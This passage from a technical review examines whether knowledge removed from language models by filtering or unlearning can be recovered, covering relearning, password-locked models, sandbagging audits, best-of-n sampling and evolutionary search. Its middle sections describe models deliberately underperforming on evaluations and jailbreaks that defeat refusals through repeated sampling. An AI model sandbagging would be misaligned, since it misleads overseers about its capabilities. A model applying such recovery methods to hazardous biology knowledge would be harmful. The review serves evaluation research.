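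Low recovery can mean that the knowledge is gone, or only that this kind of retraining doesn't recover it. Deeb and Roger point out that if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not recover the rest.

### Recovery from a few loosely related texts

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that a searcher who has none of the removed facts can still recover them by fine-tuning on harmless related text, which they called benign relearning. In one experiment, they made a small model unlearn questions and answers about fictitious authors, then fine-tuned it on some of the same material with every mention of one book removed. The model could then name that book again. Because the authors and their books were invented, it could hardly have inferred the title from other knowledge. In a similar experiment, fine-tuning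 on passages that never mentioned a Harry Potter character brought back her name. This worked in more than 70% of attempts after light unlearning, and less often after deeper unlearning.

Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned unlearned models on public articles and general paragraphs related to WMDP questions. In one example, a judge model's rating of the answer fell from 8 to 1 after unlearning and returned to 8 after fine-tuning on two public articles. This is weaker evidence than the missing book title that the knowledge was still stored in the model. The team made sure the texts did not answer the questions directly, but a capable model might still infer part of an answer from good background material.

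More recent experiments by Dang and colleagues make that less plausible. They used a method closely related to RMU that adds a fixed direction to the model's hidden states for unwanted text. In one version the direction was random, and in others it corresponded to a concept such as truthfulness or positive sentiment. The table gives scores on WMDP-Bio, where the original model scored 63.9%.

| | Random direction | Truthfulness | Positive sentiment |
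|---|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 26.8% | 29.7% | 26.5% |
| After fine-tuning on 5 biology texts | 59.0% | 25.3% | 29.1% |
| After fine-tuning on 5 cybersecurity texts | 58.1% | 34.3% | 27.6% |
| After canceling the unlearning direction | 62.8% | 62.8% | 63.8% |

With the random direction, five texts about computer security restored nearly all of the model's knowledge of biology, though they could not have taught it any biology. The model had been made to unlearn both subjects together, so the same change in the weights probably suppressed both, and undoing it for one subject also undid it for the other.

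With the two concept directions, fine-tuning on five texts recovered little or nothing, but Dang and colleagues recovered nearly everything by canceling the average difference between the hidden states of the original and unlearned models. This is strong evidence that the unlearned model still stored the knowledge, since an average difference is far too crude to contain the answers to 1,273 questions. The failure of fine-tuning was therefore not good evidence that the knowledge was gone. Canceling the difference requires the original model, which an outside attacker may not have.

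Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text about other subjects did not restore the knowledge in any version. O'Brien and colleagues had found that such text quickly undid circuit breaking, so its effect evidently depends on the suppression method. A capability that returns after unrelated training was almost certainly suppressed, but one that doesn't return may be suppressed or absent.

### Abilities hidden behind a password

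Researchers have to infer what an unlearned model still stores. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities. They fine-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They could use the password to confirm that the ability was still there. They then tried to elicit it without the password, using either demonstrations or scores.

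On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training repeatedly on a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when the subjects had different passwords.

Training on scores worked less reliably. In one form of reinforcement learning, called expert iteration, the model attempted 640 problems per round and then trained on 64 of its best answers. Fifty rounds required scoring 32,000 answers as right or wrong. The method recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining errors in code. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model with only a billion parameters that rarely solved a problem, so there were few correct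 answers to reward. Greenblatt and colleagues also locked a model so that it produced tokens from a fixed random distribution, and reinforcement learning could not find any good behavior to reinforce.

The mathematical ability was already in the weights, and the password would have brought it out immediately. A search that uses only scores can therefore fail even when the capability is present. If a filtered model succeeds just as rarely, the search should be at least as hard, because the model has no hidden ability to find. The comparison is rough, since 32,000 answers is a small number by current standards and a filtered model may still give partly correct answers.

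The successful cases probably also overstate how easy it is to recover hidden abilities. The locked model imitated a weak model that had trained on good answers, so even the weak model's poor attempts were aimed at the task and sometimes succeeded. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that models with naturally hidden abilities may lack this starting point.

Fine-tuning had also installed the lock, which may have made it unusually easy for fine-tuning to remove. To check this, the team trained 18-million-parameter models from scratch on chains of simple number functions, with the lock in place from the start. All of these models eventually unlocked with fairly few examples, but they needed two to four times as much data as models that had learned the task first and the lock later. Early suppression thus makes recovery somewhat slower, and an evaluator could mistake a slow recovery for new learning.

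### Sandbagging tests since 2025

Later studies mostly use locked models as stand-ins for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in an evaluation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes a contest in which a blue team had to identify the sandbaggers among five models prepared by a red team. Two were sandbaggers with 70 billion parameters that imitated an 8-billion-parameter model unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on computer-security puzzles. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion.

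Without training the models, the blue team classified one of the five correctly in 160 person-hours. It wrongly trusted Cedar and suspected all three harmless models. One of these, Yew, was a copy of the 8-billion-parameter model with extra layers that did nothing, so it did poorly only because it was a weaker model. The blue team thought it 95% likely that Yew was sandbagging, mistaking an absent capability for a suppressed one.

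In a second phase, the blue team could fine-tune the models and had another 80 person-hours. It now caught Cedar but still got only two of the five right, partly because it ran out of time. Later analysis showed that a single correct demonstration of a task restored both sandbaggers' full performance on it. For Oak, the demonstration raised performance on the security puzzles by about 35 percentage points, although the trigger itself accounted for only 13, so the demonstration evidently did more than undo the sandbagging.

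Harmless models sometimes improved too. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions after training on one demonstration. In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, but the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration. Quick improvement from a single example is therefore a good sign of suppression only if the example does not help with the test in some other way.

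Training on demonstrations of other tasks had mixed effects on the security puzzles. A science demonstration raised Cedar's score by 17 points, but demonstrations of other tasks barely raised Oak's. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests helped neither. Where nobody can write a good demonstration, Taylor and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning, but they note that a model could defeat it by performing so consistently badly that there is never a good answer to reward. They also caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for reasons of their own. Both sandbagging models in the study came from the same original model.

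Other researchers have recovered hidden abilities without training on answers. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 comparison of methods, found that prompting and fine-tuning could unlock hidden abilities but that steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, could not. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that steering can also unlock multiple-choice reasoning when where and how to steer are better chosen. The technique matched fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It also worked on models that had learned to sandbag through reinforcement learning.

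Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, switched off attention heads in models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Attention heads move information between tokens, and many of them normally act in groups. The team told four models either to answer exam questions honestly or to get them wrong, and measured which heads became less coordinated with their group in the second case. Switching off those heads during sandbagging recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off randomly chosen heads did on average, in all 16 combinations of model and grouping method. It lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. The size of the recovery varied between models. Because switching off a component cannot add knowledge, any knowledge recovered this way must already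 have been stored in the model.

### A test that separates suppressed from absent

Deeb and Roger's experiment can serve as a general procedure if the evaluator also runs a control model that never saw any of the material.

1. Collect facts that the model is supposed to lack, and divide them into a training part and a test part so that knowing one part gives no help with the other.
2. Fine-tune the model on the training part, trying several learning rates so that a poor choice doesn't hide a recovery, and measure its accuracy on the test part.
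3. Do the same with the control model. Its score shows how much the training helps through exam technique, guessing or hidden overlap between the parts.
4. Do the same with a model that has all the knowledge, such as the original model before unlearning. Its score is the ceiling.
5. Calculate (A − N)/(F − N), where A is the score of the model under test, N that of the control and F that of the model with full knowledge. A value near 1 means that nearly everything is still stored, and a value near 0 means that the test found nothing stored.

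One of Deeb and Roger's checks shows how far off this estimate can be. They taught a model the invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. They then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half, so the first half still held everything it had learned. Unlearning lowered its accuracy to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%. With 31.2% for the control and 98% as the ceiling, the formula gives about 0.78, but the true value was 1. The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum, and a low value is a reason to also try steering, switching off components or canceling the unlearning direction.

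The control matters most when the two parts are not fully independent. Deeb and Roger found that some questions in the full WMDP set rely on the same facts or test general skills, so part of what a model learns from one question can carry over to others. They built a reduced version for their own test. After Rosati and colleagues trained a filtered model on some WMDP-Bio questions, it scored well above chance on others. Without a control, an evaluator might mistake that result for hidden knowledge.

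A good control for an unlearned model is an otherwise identical model trained on filtered data, but few developers train one. Testing a filtered model for leaked knowledge is harder, because the control would need even cleaner data. Developers could plant invented facts in the documents the filter targets, then train the finished model on some of those facts. If the model could then recall any of the others, the filter must have let them through.

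The procedure works for facts but not for skills. Deeb and Roger give the example of programming, which can't be divided into two independent parts because practice on any set of problems helps with nearly any other. If a filtered model becomes a competent programmer after ten worked examples, it may already have had the skill, or it may have built it quickly from logic, mathematics and ordinary language. Training a second model with a stricter filter would help to show which. If it improved just as fast, it probably built the skill from material the filter was meant to keep, rather than learning it from programming text that the filter missed.

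## Repeated sampling and best-of-n selection

Best-of-n sampling, the simplest feedback-driven search, can only find answers that the model could already produce, so its success depends on how often the model produces them. If filtering lowers the chance of a correct answer to one in a thousand, the search needs about a thousand samples on average, but it becomes impractical if the chance falls to one in a quadrillion.

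### How many attempts a success takes

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success, which researchers call pass@k, is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A similar argument gives E, the expected number of attempts needed for one success. The searcher always makes one attempt and, with probability 1 − p, fails and has to start again. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

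If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1/1000, the first success takes 1,000 attempts on average. The chance of at least one success is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000. Checking the answers takes little time if a program can do it, but a person who needs five minutes for each would spend about 83 hours on the first thousand.

Long answers are much harder to find. If an answer requires 50 independent choices and the model makes each one correctly half the time, p is 2^−50, or about 10^−15. At a million answers generated and scored per second, finding a correct one would still take 36 years on average. But if the model made each choice correctly 90% of the time, p would be about 0.005, and 200 attempts would usually be enough. A filter can therefore make complete answers impractical to find even when the model still often gets each step right, and a small improvement at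 every step can make them practical to find again.

This calculation assumes that the scorer gives no credit until the whole answer is right. A searcher who could check each of the 50 choices separately would need only about 100 attempts in total. This is why cumulative search, the subject of the next section, is attractive.

Across a set of questions, success rises more slowly than the formula for a single question implies, because the easy questions are mostly solved in the first few attempts, leaving the hard ones. For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so halving the failures takes roughly twice as many attempts. By contrast, on a single question with p = 1/2, each additional attempt halves the chance of failure.

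In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed that failure on each question falls exponentially with the number of attempts, k. The average failure rate across questions falls only as a power law, k^−b, if the density of questions near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), where p is the chance of solving a question in one attempt. They found this pattern when small language models attempted 128 mathematics problems.

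Extrapolating such curves to a filtered model is risky. After 10,000 failed attempts, an evaluator can't tell whether p, the chance of success per attempt, is 10^−5 or 10^−15, and any estimate from a fitted curve rests on the curve's assumed shape. The usual curves approach 100% as attempts increase, so they predict that the model will eventually answer every question, including any that the filter has put out of practical reach.

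### How far selection can move a model

Best-of-n sampling in effect creates a new model whose answers tend to score higher than the original's. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the selected answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely selection made each answer. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

To see how large the change can be, rank all possible answers by score on a scale from 0 to 1, so that an ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on it. The best of n answers falls below a point u only if all n of them do, which has probability u^n. Its density at u is therefore n·u^(n−1), compared with 1 for an ordinary answer. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio gives

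∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1000, this is 6.9 − 1.0, or about 5.9 nats. Raising n to a million takes a thousand times as much compute but increases it only to 12.8 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers often treated as exact, is an upper limit. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Selection can at most make the higher-scoring output certain, a change of log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The formula is nearly exact when the same answer is unlikely to come up twice among the n draws, as with most long texts.

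A model that always gave the correct answer to the 50-choice problem would have a KL divergence of 50·log 2, or 34.7 nats, from the original, far more than best-of-1000 can produce. A simpler limit leads to the same conclusion. If an answer has probability p on each draw, the chance that it appears in n draws is at most np, so selection can make it at most n times as likely. Best-of-1000 raises a probability of 10^−15 to at most 10^−12. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same KL limit, along with limits on a related family of measures, the Rényi divergences. The limit on the most extreme member of that family is log n, which corresponds to the same factor of n.

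Comparing answers with each other can make selection look more powerful than this. Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of n answers beats a new answer from the same model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 99.9% for n = 1000. A filtered model could come close to that rate even if all its answers were wrong, because its best answers would only have to beat other wrong answers.

### Coverage and what filtering does to it

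For a question that an answer gets either right or wrong, p is all the searcher needs to know about the model. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, extend the idea to whole tasks with many possible questions and answers. They compare the model with a reference that does the task well, such as an expert. The coverage profile is

Cov_N = probability that expert(y | x) / model(y | x) ≥ N,

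where x is a random question, y is an answer drawn from the expert, and the ratio compares how likely the expert and the model are to give it. In other words, Cov_N is the share of the expert's answers that the model is at least N times less likely to give. Despite its name, the coverage profile measures gaps in coverage, so a low value is good.

Best-of-n succeeds if the model has good coverage and the scorer is accurate. If the model is at most 100 times less likely than the expert to give a good answer, a few hundred draws will probably include one. More precisely, if Cov_M is at most one half, 2M·log(1/ε) draws bring the average score to within Cov_M + ε of the expert's. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, this takes about 920 draws. If the model fails to cover 5% of the expert's answers at M = 100, its average score after selection is at most six percentage points below the expert's.

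Good coverage is also necessary for the search to match the expert on every possible task, because of the factor-of-n limit. If the model is at least 2N times less likely than the expert to give certain answers, N draws can raise their probability to at most half the expert's. When those are the only correct answers, the search falls short of the expert by at least half of Cov_2N. But a real task may have correct answers that the expert never gives, and the model might find one of those instead. The theorem therefore does not show that poor coverage makes the search fail on the particular task the searcher cares about, only that it does so on some task.

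Filtering can reduce coverage by removing good answers from the training data. Chen, Huang and colleagues assume that the training data contain good answers with reasonable probability, and they see "little hope" of good coverage otherwise. They bound the gaps in the model's coverage by the sum of two terms, one for how poorly the model covers its training data and one for how poorly the data cover the expert's answers. A filter that removes the expert's answers makes the second term so large that the bound no longer guarantees anything.

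Coverage may still be good without a guarantee. The chess models trained without any examples of check still learned something about legal moves, and the filtered protein models still improved on viral proteins as they grew. A filtered model may likewise assign some probability to a correct answer by generalizing from related material, but no theorem determines how much, so researchers have to measure it.

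The loss figures from the filtering experiments are a poor substitute for that measurement. Chen, Huang and colleagues trained small models to find paths through graphs, using two kinds of puzzle that the models could not learn to tell apart, one making up 90% of the training examples and the other 10%. The models' KL divergence from the training data kept falling during training, but their coverage improved and then declined as they got worse at the rarer kind. In a second experiment, KL divergence grew in proportion to path length while coverage stayed about the same.

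Rathi and Radford, like Glarou and Jaggi, measured how well filtered models predict medical papers, so we can't infer much from their results about how many samples a searcher would need to get a correct medical answer. A more direct test would be to sample a filtered model and its unfiltered twin many times on the same open-ended questions and compare their pass@k curves. The ratio of the number of samples each model needs to reach the same success rate would measure how much the filter multiplies the searcher's work.

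### Lucky guesses and weak scorers

A rising pass@k curve can also come from guessing. On the four-option questions that O'Brien and colleagues used to test their filtered models, random guessing would find the right answer within ten attempts 94% of the time. Repeated sampling on such questions would make nearly any model appear to have recovered the removed knowledge.

Random guessing can also succeed on questions that aren't multiple choice. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guesser would get 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers. Among 25 grade-school mathematics problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of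 attempts, they found at least one sound solution to 24. On similarly difficult AIME problems, they found sound solutions to five of six, leaving out one unclear case. Rare successes can therefore reflect real ability. For programming, they rely on the tests that come with each problem, since a program is very unlikely to pass all of them by luck.

An unlearning experiment shows how much repeated guessing can achieve when a model lacks the knowledge. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) asked small models about fictitious authors, drew up to 128 answers per question and had another model judge whether any of them implied the correct answer. One model had trained on the facts, and another had trained in the same way without them, much like a model trained on filtered data. The rest had trained on the facts and then unlearned them. The table gives the share of questions with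 at least one answer that the judge accepted.

| Model | 1 answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the facts | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Unlearned with NPO, a common method | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| Never trained on the facts | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| Unlearned with RULE, the team's own method | 0.1% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that nearly all existing unlearning methods leak. The NPO figure of 74.5% is weaker support for this than it looks, because the model that never saw the facts reached 62.2%. The facts are about invented authors, so that model presumably got there through plausible guesses and a lenient judge. Measured from 62.2%, the NPO model recovered a little under half of the possible gain. The RULE model scored far below the model that never saw the facts, so it has probably learned to avoid plausible answers, which is different from not knowing the facts.

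A second benchmark, based on news articles, includes an example of a lucky guess. One question asks what number replaced 666 on a Polish bus route to the town of Hel. A model retrained without the articles gave the right answer, 669, in at least one of 64 attempts.

Drawing more answers produces more scorer errors as well as more lucky guesses. Suppose a scorer accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones. If p is 1/1000, only about one accepted answer in eleven is correct, and drawing more answers doesn't improve that proportion. If filtering lowers p to one in a million, the apparent success rate barely changes, because the searcher still finds an accepted answer after about 100 draws. But only about one in 10,000 accepted answers is then correct.

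The choice of scorer can change real results just as much. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, unchanged, to a 7-billion-parameter model that had refused all of them on a single try. The success rate was 100% when they counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and 50% when a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request. In a separate comparison of attacks, the average success rate for one type was 96.0% by the first standard and 2.7% by the second.

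Even the stricter standard doesn't test whether an answer is true. This matters especially for a filtered model, which can still write fluent, specific and confident text on a subject it knows little about. A searcher who can't tell such text from a correct answer gains nothing from drawing more samples.

### Repeated attempts to get past refusals

Some of the best-known results on repeated sampling come from attempts to get past a model's refusals. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) found that such attempts succeed on a larger share of harmful requests as the number of attempts grows, roughly following a power law. They counted even an incomplete answer as a success if it contained relevant information.

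The finding has broadly held up, although researchers disagree about the exact curve. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive the power law by assuming that the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the curve is an exact power law, finding that the exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows. Success had already risen faster than a power law for one of the models that Hughes and colleagues tested. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every request to that model succeeded within the budget,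 so there were no very hard requests to slow the rise in the average.

Schaeffer and colleagues found the same power law in mathematics, where the models weren't refusing anything, so an evaluator can't tell from the curve's shape whether a search has defeated a refusal or found a rare correct answer. To tell which happened, the evaluator needs to know what the model could do before it started refusing.

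In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made this comparison by making models refuse mathematics and biology questions they had previously been willing to answer, then using jailbreaks to get past the refusals. The best jailbreaks roughly restored the original accuracy, while the worst lowered it by as much as 92%. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that more capable models lose less, with average losses ranging from 33.1% of normal performance in the weakest model tested to 7.7% in the strongest. A developer therefore can't rely on jailbreaks to make the answers worse. But both studies measure success against the model's own normal ability, and even a fully successful jailbreak only gives the searcher what the model could already do.

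Repeated sampling also overcomes refusals more easily than missing knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues noticed that when an unlearned model produced the first token of a hidden answer, it often produced the rest with high confidence. Getting past a refusal may similarly take one unlikely step followed by many likely ones. Suppose a model begins to answer only once in a thousand attempts, but then gets each of the next 49 steps right 99% of the time. A complete answer would take about 1,600 attempts on average. A model that lacks the knowledge is uncertain at every step. If it had to guess between two equally likely options at each of 50 steps, it would need about 10^15 attempts.

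Nguyen and colleagues call their finding "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion", which describes refusal training well. Their result and the power laws are evidence about propensity, and they give developers good reason not to rely on refusals against a persistent user. They are much weaker evidence about a capability that is absent. If a model trained without chess text also refused to discuss chess, enough attempts would probably get it to suggest a move, but the move would be no better than its knowledge of chess allowed.

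## Evolutionary search over outputs, prompts and weights

Best-of-n sampling draws every answer from the same unchanged model, so failed attempts don't make later ones more likely to succeed. Evolutionary search instead starts each round from the best candidates of the previous round. It can reach answers that are far too unlikely to appear in a single draw, if the scorer gives higher scores to partial progress.

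The search keeps a population of candidates, which may be random at first. Each round creates new candidates, either by changing one at random (mutation) or by combining two (crossover), then scores them and keeps the better ones as parents for the next round.

The candidates can be anything the searcher can copy and alter. A user of a hosted model can evolve its answers or the prompts that produce them. Someone who has the weights can evolve them too.

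As in the earlier 50-choice problem, if the scorer identifies each correct step, the attempts needed for each step add up instead of multiplying. Ten steps that take about 1,000 attempts each need only about 10,000 in total. But a single step with a probability of 10^−15 would make the solution infeasible to find, however easy the other nine were. For a filtered model, the difficulty of the hardest remaining step therefore matters more than the average difficulty.

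### The 28-character phrase

The biologist Richard Dawkins gave the best-known illustration in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). A program has to find METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, a line from *Hamlet* that is 28 characters long, including spaces. Each character can be any of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27^28 possible strings, or about 10^40. Blind guessing at ten million strings a second would take more than 10^25 years on average.

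If the scorer shows which characters are correct and the search keeps them, each position takes 27 random guesses on average, so all 28 positions take about 28 × 27 = 756 guesses. Dawkins's program instead made copies of the current string with random errors and kept the copy closest to the target. In the run printed in the book, it finished in 43 generations.

The reduction in tries depends on how finely the scorer measures partial matches. If it detects only fully correct blocks of m characters, the search needs about (28/m) × 27^m tries.

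| Characters in each credited block | Expected tries |
|---|---|
| 1 | 756 |
| 2 | 10,206 |
| 4 | 3.7 million |
| 7 | 42 billion |
| 14 | 2.2 × 10^20 |
| 28 (the whole phrase) | 1.2 × 10^40 |

In the last row, every wrong string gets the same score, so selection can't favor one over another and the search is no better than blind guessing.

The example is also limited because the scorer already contains the phrase. The phrase amounts to 28 × log₂ 27, or about 133 bits, and the search copies them from the scorer into the string. This is importing, and a searcher who could write this scorer would not need the search. Dawkins acknowledged a related weakness, that natural evolution has no distant target. To restore a filtered capability, a searcher would need a scorer that recognizes progress without containing the answer, as a set of software tests or a laboratory measurement sometimes can.

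### Picbreeder and deceptive objectives

In interactive evolution, a person does the scoring by picking which of the program's candidates to breed from, so nobody has to define in advance what counts as good. On the website Picbreeder, more than 1,000 users bred almost 10,000 images over seven years, according to Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment*.

A small network generates each image by calculating each pixel's brightness from its coordinates. The first networks have five connections, and mutation gradually adds more. Users can publish an image they like, and others can continue evolving it. The networks were never trained on pictures, yet users bred recognizable butterflies, cars, faces and a skull. The functions inside the networks tend to produce symmetry and repetition, but users supplied the knowledge of what a skull looks like through their choices.

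Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to breed six of these images again without people, using the same software but scoring each candidate by how closely its pixels matched the target image. They also ran a larger search, with 150 candidates per generation instead of 15 and up to 30,000 generations.

| Target image | Generations it took on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 |
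|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The software had produced all six images before, so it did not cause the failures. The scoring also worked when the task was easy enough. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the right network structure for the simple pattern and left the search to find only the connection strengths, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

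They blame the objective. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a donut and a dish, and a search that scored images on their resemblance to a skull would have discarded them. Researchers call such an objective deceptive, because following it leads away from the solution. The one run that found the eye took 4,840 generations and passed through images that looked increasingly like an eye. Even the successful runs built their images piece by piece. Their crescents used about 20 functions on average, compared with seven in the original.

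In an image network, changing one connection can alter the whole picture, so a network whose picture is close to the target may still be a poor starting point for reaching it. Dawkins's phrase doesn't have this problem, because each letter is right or wrong regardless of the others.

Woolley and Stanley chose their targets from images that users had already found, out of thousands that could have turned up, so their result doesn't show that people can steer a search where formulas fail. They say that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch, and that users who came to the site with a particular image in mind were often frustrated. They also tried only one measure of similarity, although they argue that a more accurate one would have penalized the early ancestors even more. Picbreeder is good evidence that selection by taste can produce things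 nobody planned, but weak evidence that it can produce something chosen in advance, such as a specific ability that filtering removed.

One response to deceptive objectives is novelty search, which keeps candidates that behave differently from earlier ones, whatever their score. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score helps guide the search. Woolley and Stanley cite experiments in which novelty search solved deceptive mazes more often than a search that rewarded progress toward the goal. However, a maze has few enough places that always going somewhere new will eventually lead to the exit, whereas a language model can keep producing new but useless text indefinitely.

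### Programs evolved with a language model

Most random changes to a computer program break it. FunSearch (2024) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind, therefore use a language model to propose the changes. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve's loop. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, a program that scores other programs. The system puts earlier programs into a prompt, asks language models to modify them, runs the results and adds the best correct ones to its database. It also keeps the database varied so that one early success doesn't crowd out the other programs.

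The language model's weights don't change during the search, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out, so anything learned accumulates in the database and the prompts. That project used an open-source system modeled on AlphaEvolve to look for grids of zeros and ones that avoid certain patterns and have as many ones as possible.

These systems can produce results that were not in the model's training data. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) matched or beat some of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results using models whose training data ended several months before AlphaEvolve appeared. The models could not have memorized those results, so they must have assembled them from mathematics and programming they had learned in training. This is a reason to take evolutionary search seriously, but nobody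 had filtered out the mathematics it relied on, and the evaluator could check each answer automatically.

Gideoni and colleagues tested how much the evolutionary part contributes by comparing ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. Best-of-n matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other method also showed the model randomly selected earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of their scores, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

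Selecting good parents evidently added little on these problems, although Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each. But AlphaEvolve did better than the simple methods on one problem, where the goal is to find as many vectors as possible that satisfy a geometric condition in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found 593, the simple methods found 438, and ShinkaEvolve found 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from evolution. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its best results needed several components working together.

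Human knowledge made a larger difference. ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing of circles into a square from an earlier study in all three runs when its prompt contained expert hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. On another problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the published bound only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem by hand, all three methods reached 0.3482. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve worked for many months to discover the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions.

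Evolutionary search can also change prompts. GEPA, for example, records lessons from earlier attempts in ordinary language and uses them to guide later changes. These notes could give a filtered model knowledge missing from its weights, but the search would first have to discover it. If a person writes the hints, as in the circle-packing prompt, the knowledge comes from outside the search. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) found that a shortage of good ideas can limit this kind of search in scientific subjects, and that adding outside research improved results.

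*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems, each lasting 100 rounds. The best program was typically only four to six generations removed from the starting one, so most rounds produced programs that were not its ancestors. About 30% of the lines of code the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. The team also took 15 programs from the middle of mathematics runs and tuned their numerical settings with a standard optimizer, with up to 24 evaluations for each. In 13 cases, this matched or beat the best score of the entire run.

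They also reran the exact prompts that had led to 36 record-setting programs, ten times each. The models almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. This suggests the models could readily write good programs once the prompt contained a decent one. The 76% figure somewhat overstates how repeatable the breakthroughs were, because the programs in the prompts already achieved part of that score.

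The evaluator can also mislead the search. Two of the four systems overfitted to the visible tests on at least 30% of the programming-contest problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its score on the visible tests but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden ones.

In these experiments, the evaluator mainly sorted good proposals from bad ones, and the proposals came from the model's existing knowledge and the people who set up the problem. A filtered model that still knows mathematics and programming could presumably use the same kind of search on any problem whose solutions a program can check. If the filter removed the knowledge that good proposals depend on, more rounds might mostly produce variations on weak proposals.

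### Evolution strategies on the weights

Evolution strategies apply the same idea to the weights. Each round makes N copies of the model, adds different random noise to the weights of each copy and scores the answers. It then moves the original weights toward the noise that scored well and away from the noise that scored badly. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, use the update

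θ_new = θ + (α/N) · Σ Zₙεₙ, with Zₙ = (Rₙ − R̄)/s.

Here θ stands for all the weights, and copy n has the weights θ + σεₙ, where εₙ is random noise and σ sets its size. The reward for copy n is Rₙ, the rewards in that round have mean R̄ and standard deviation s, and α is the step size.

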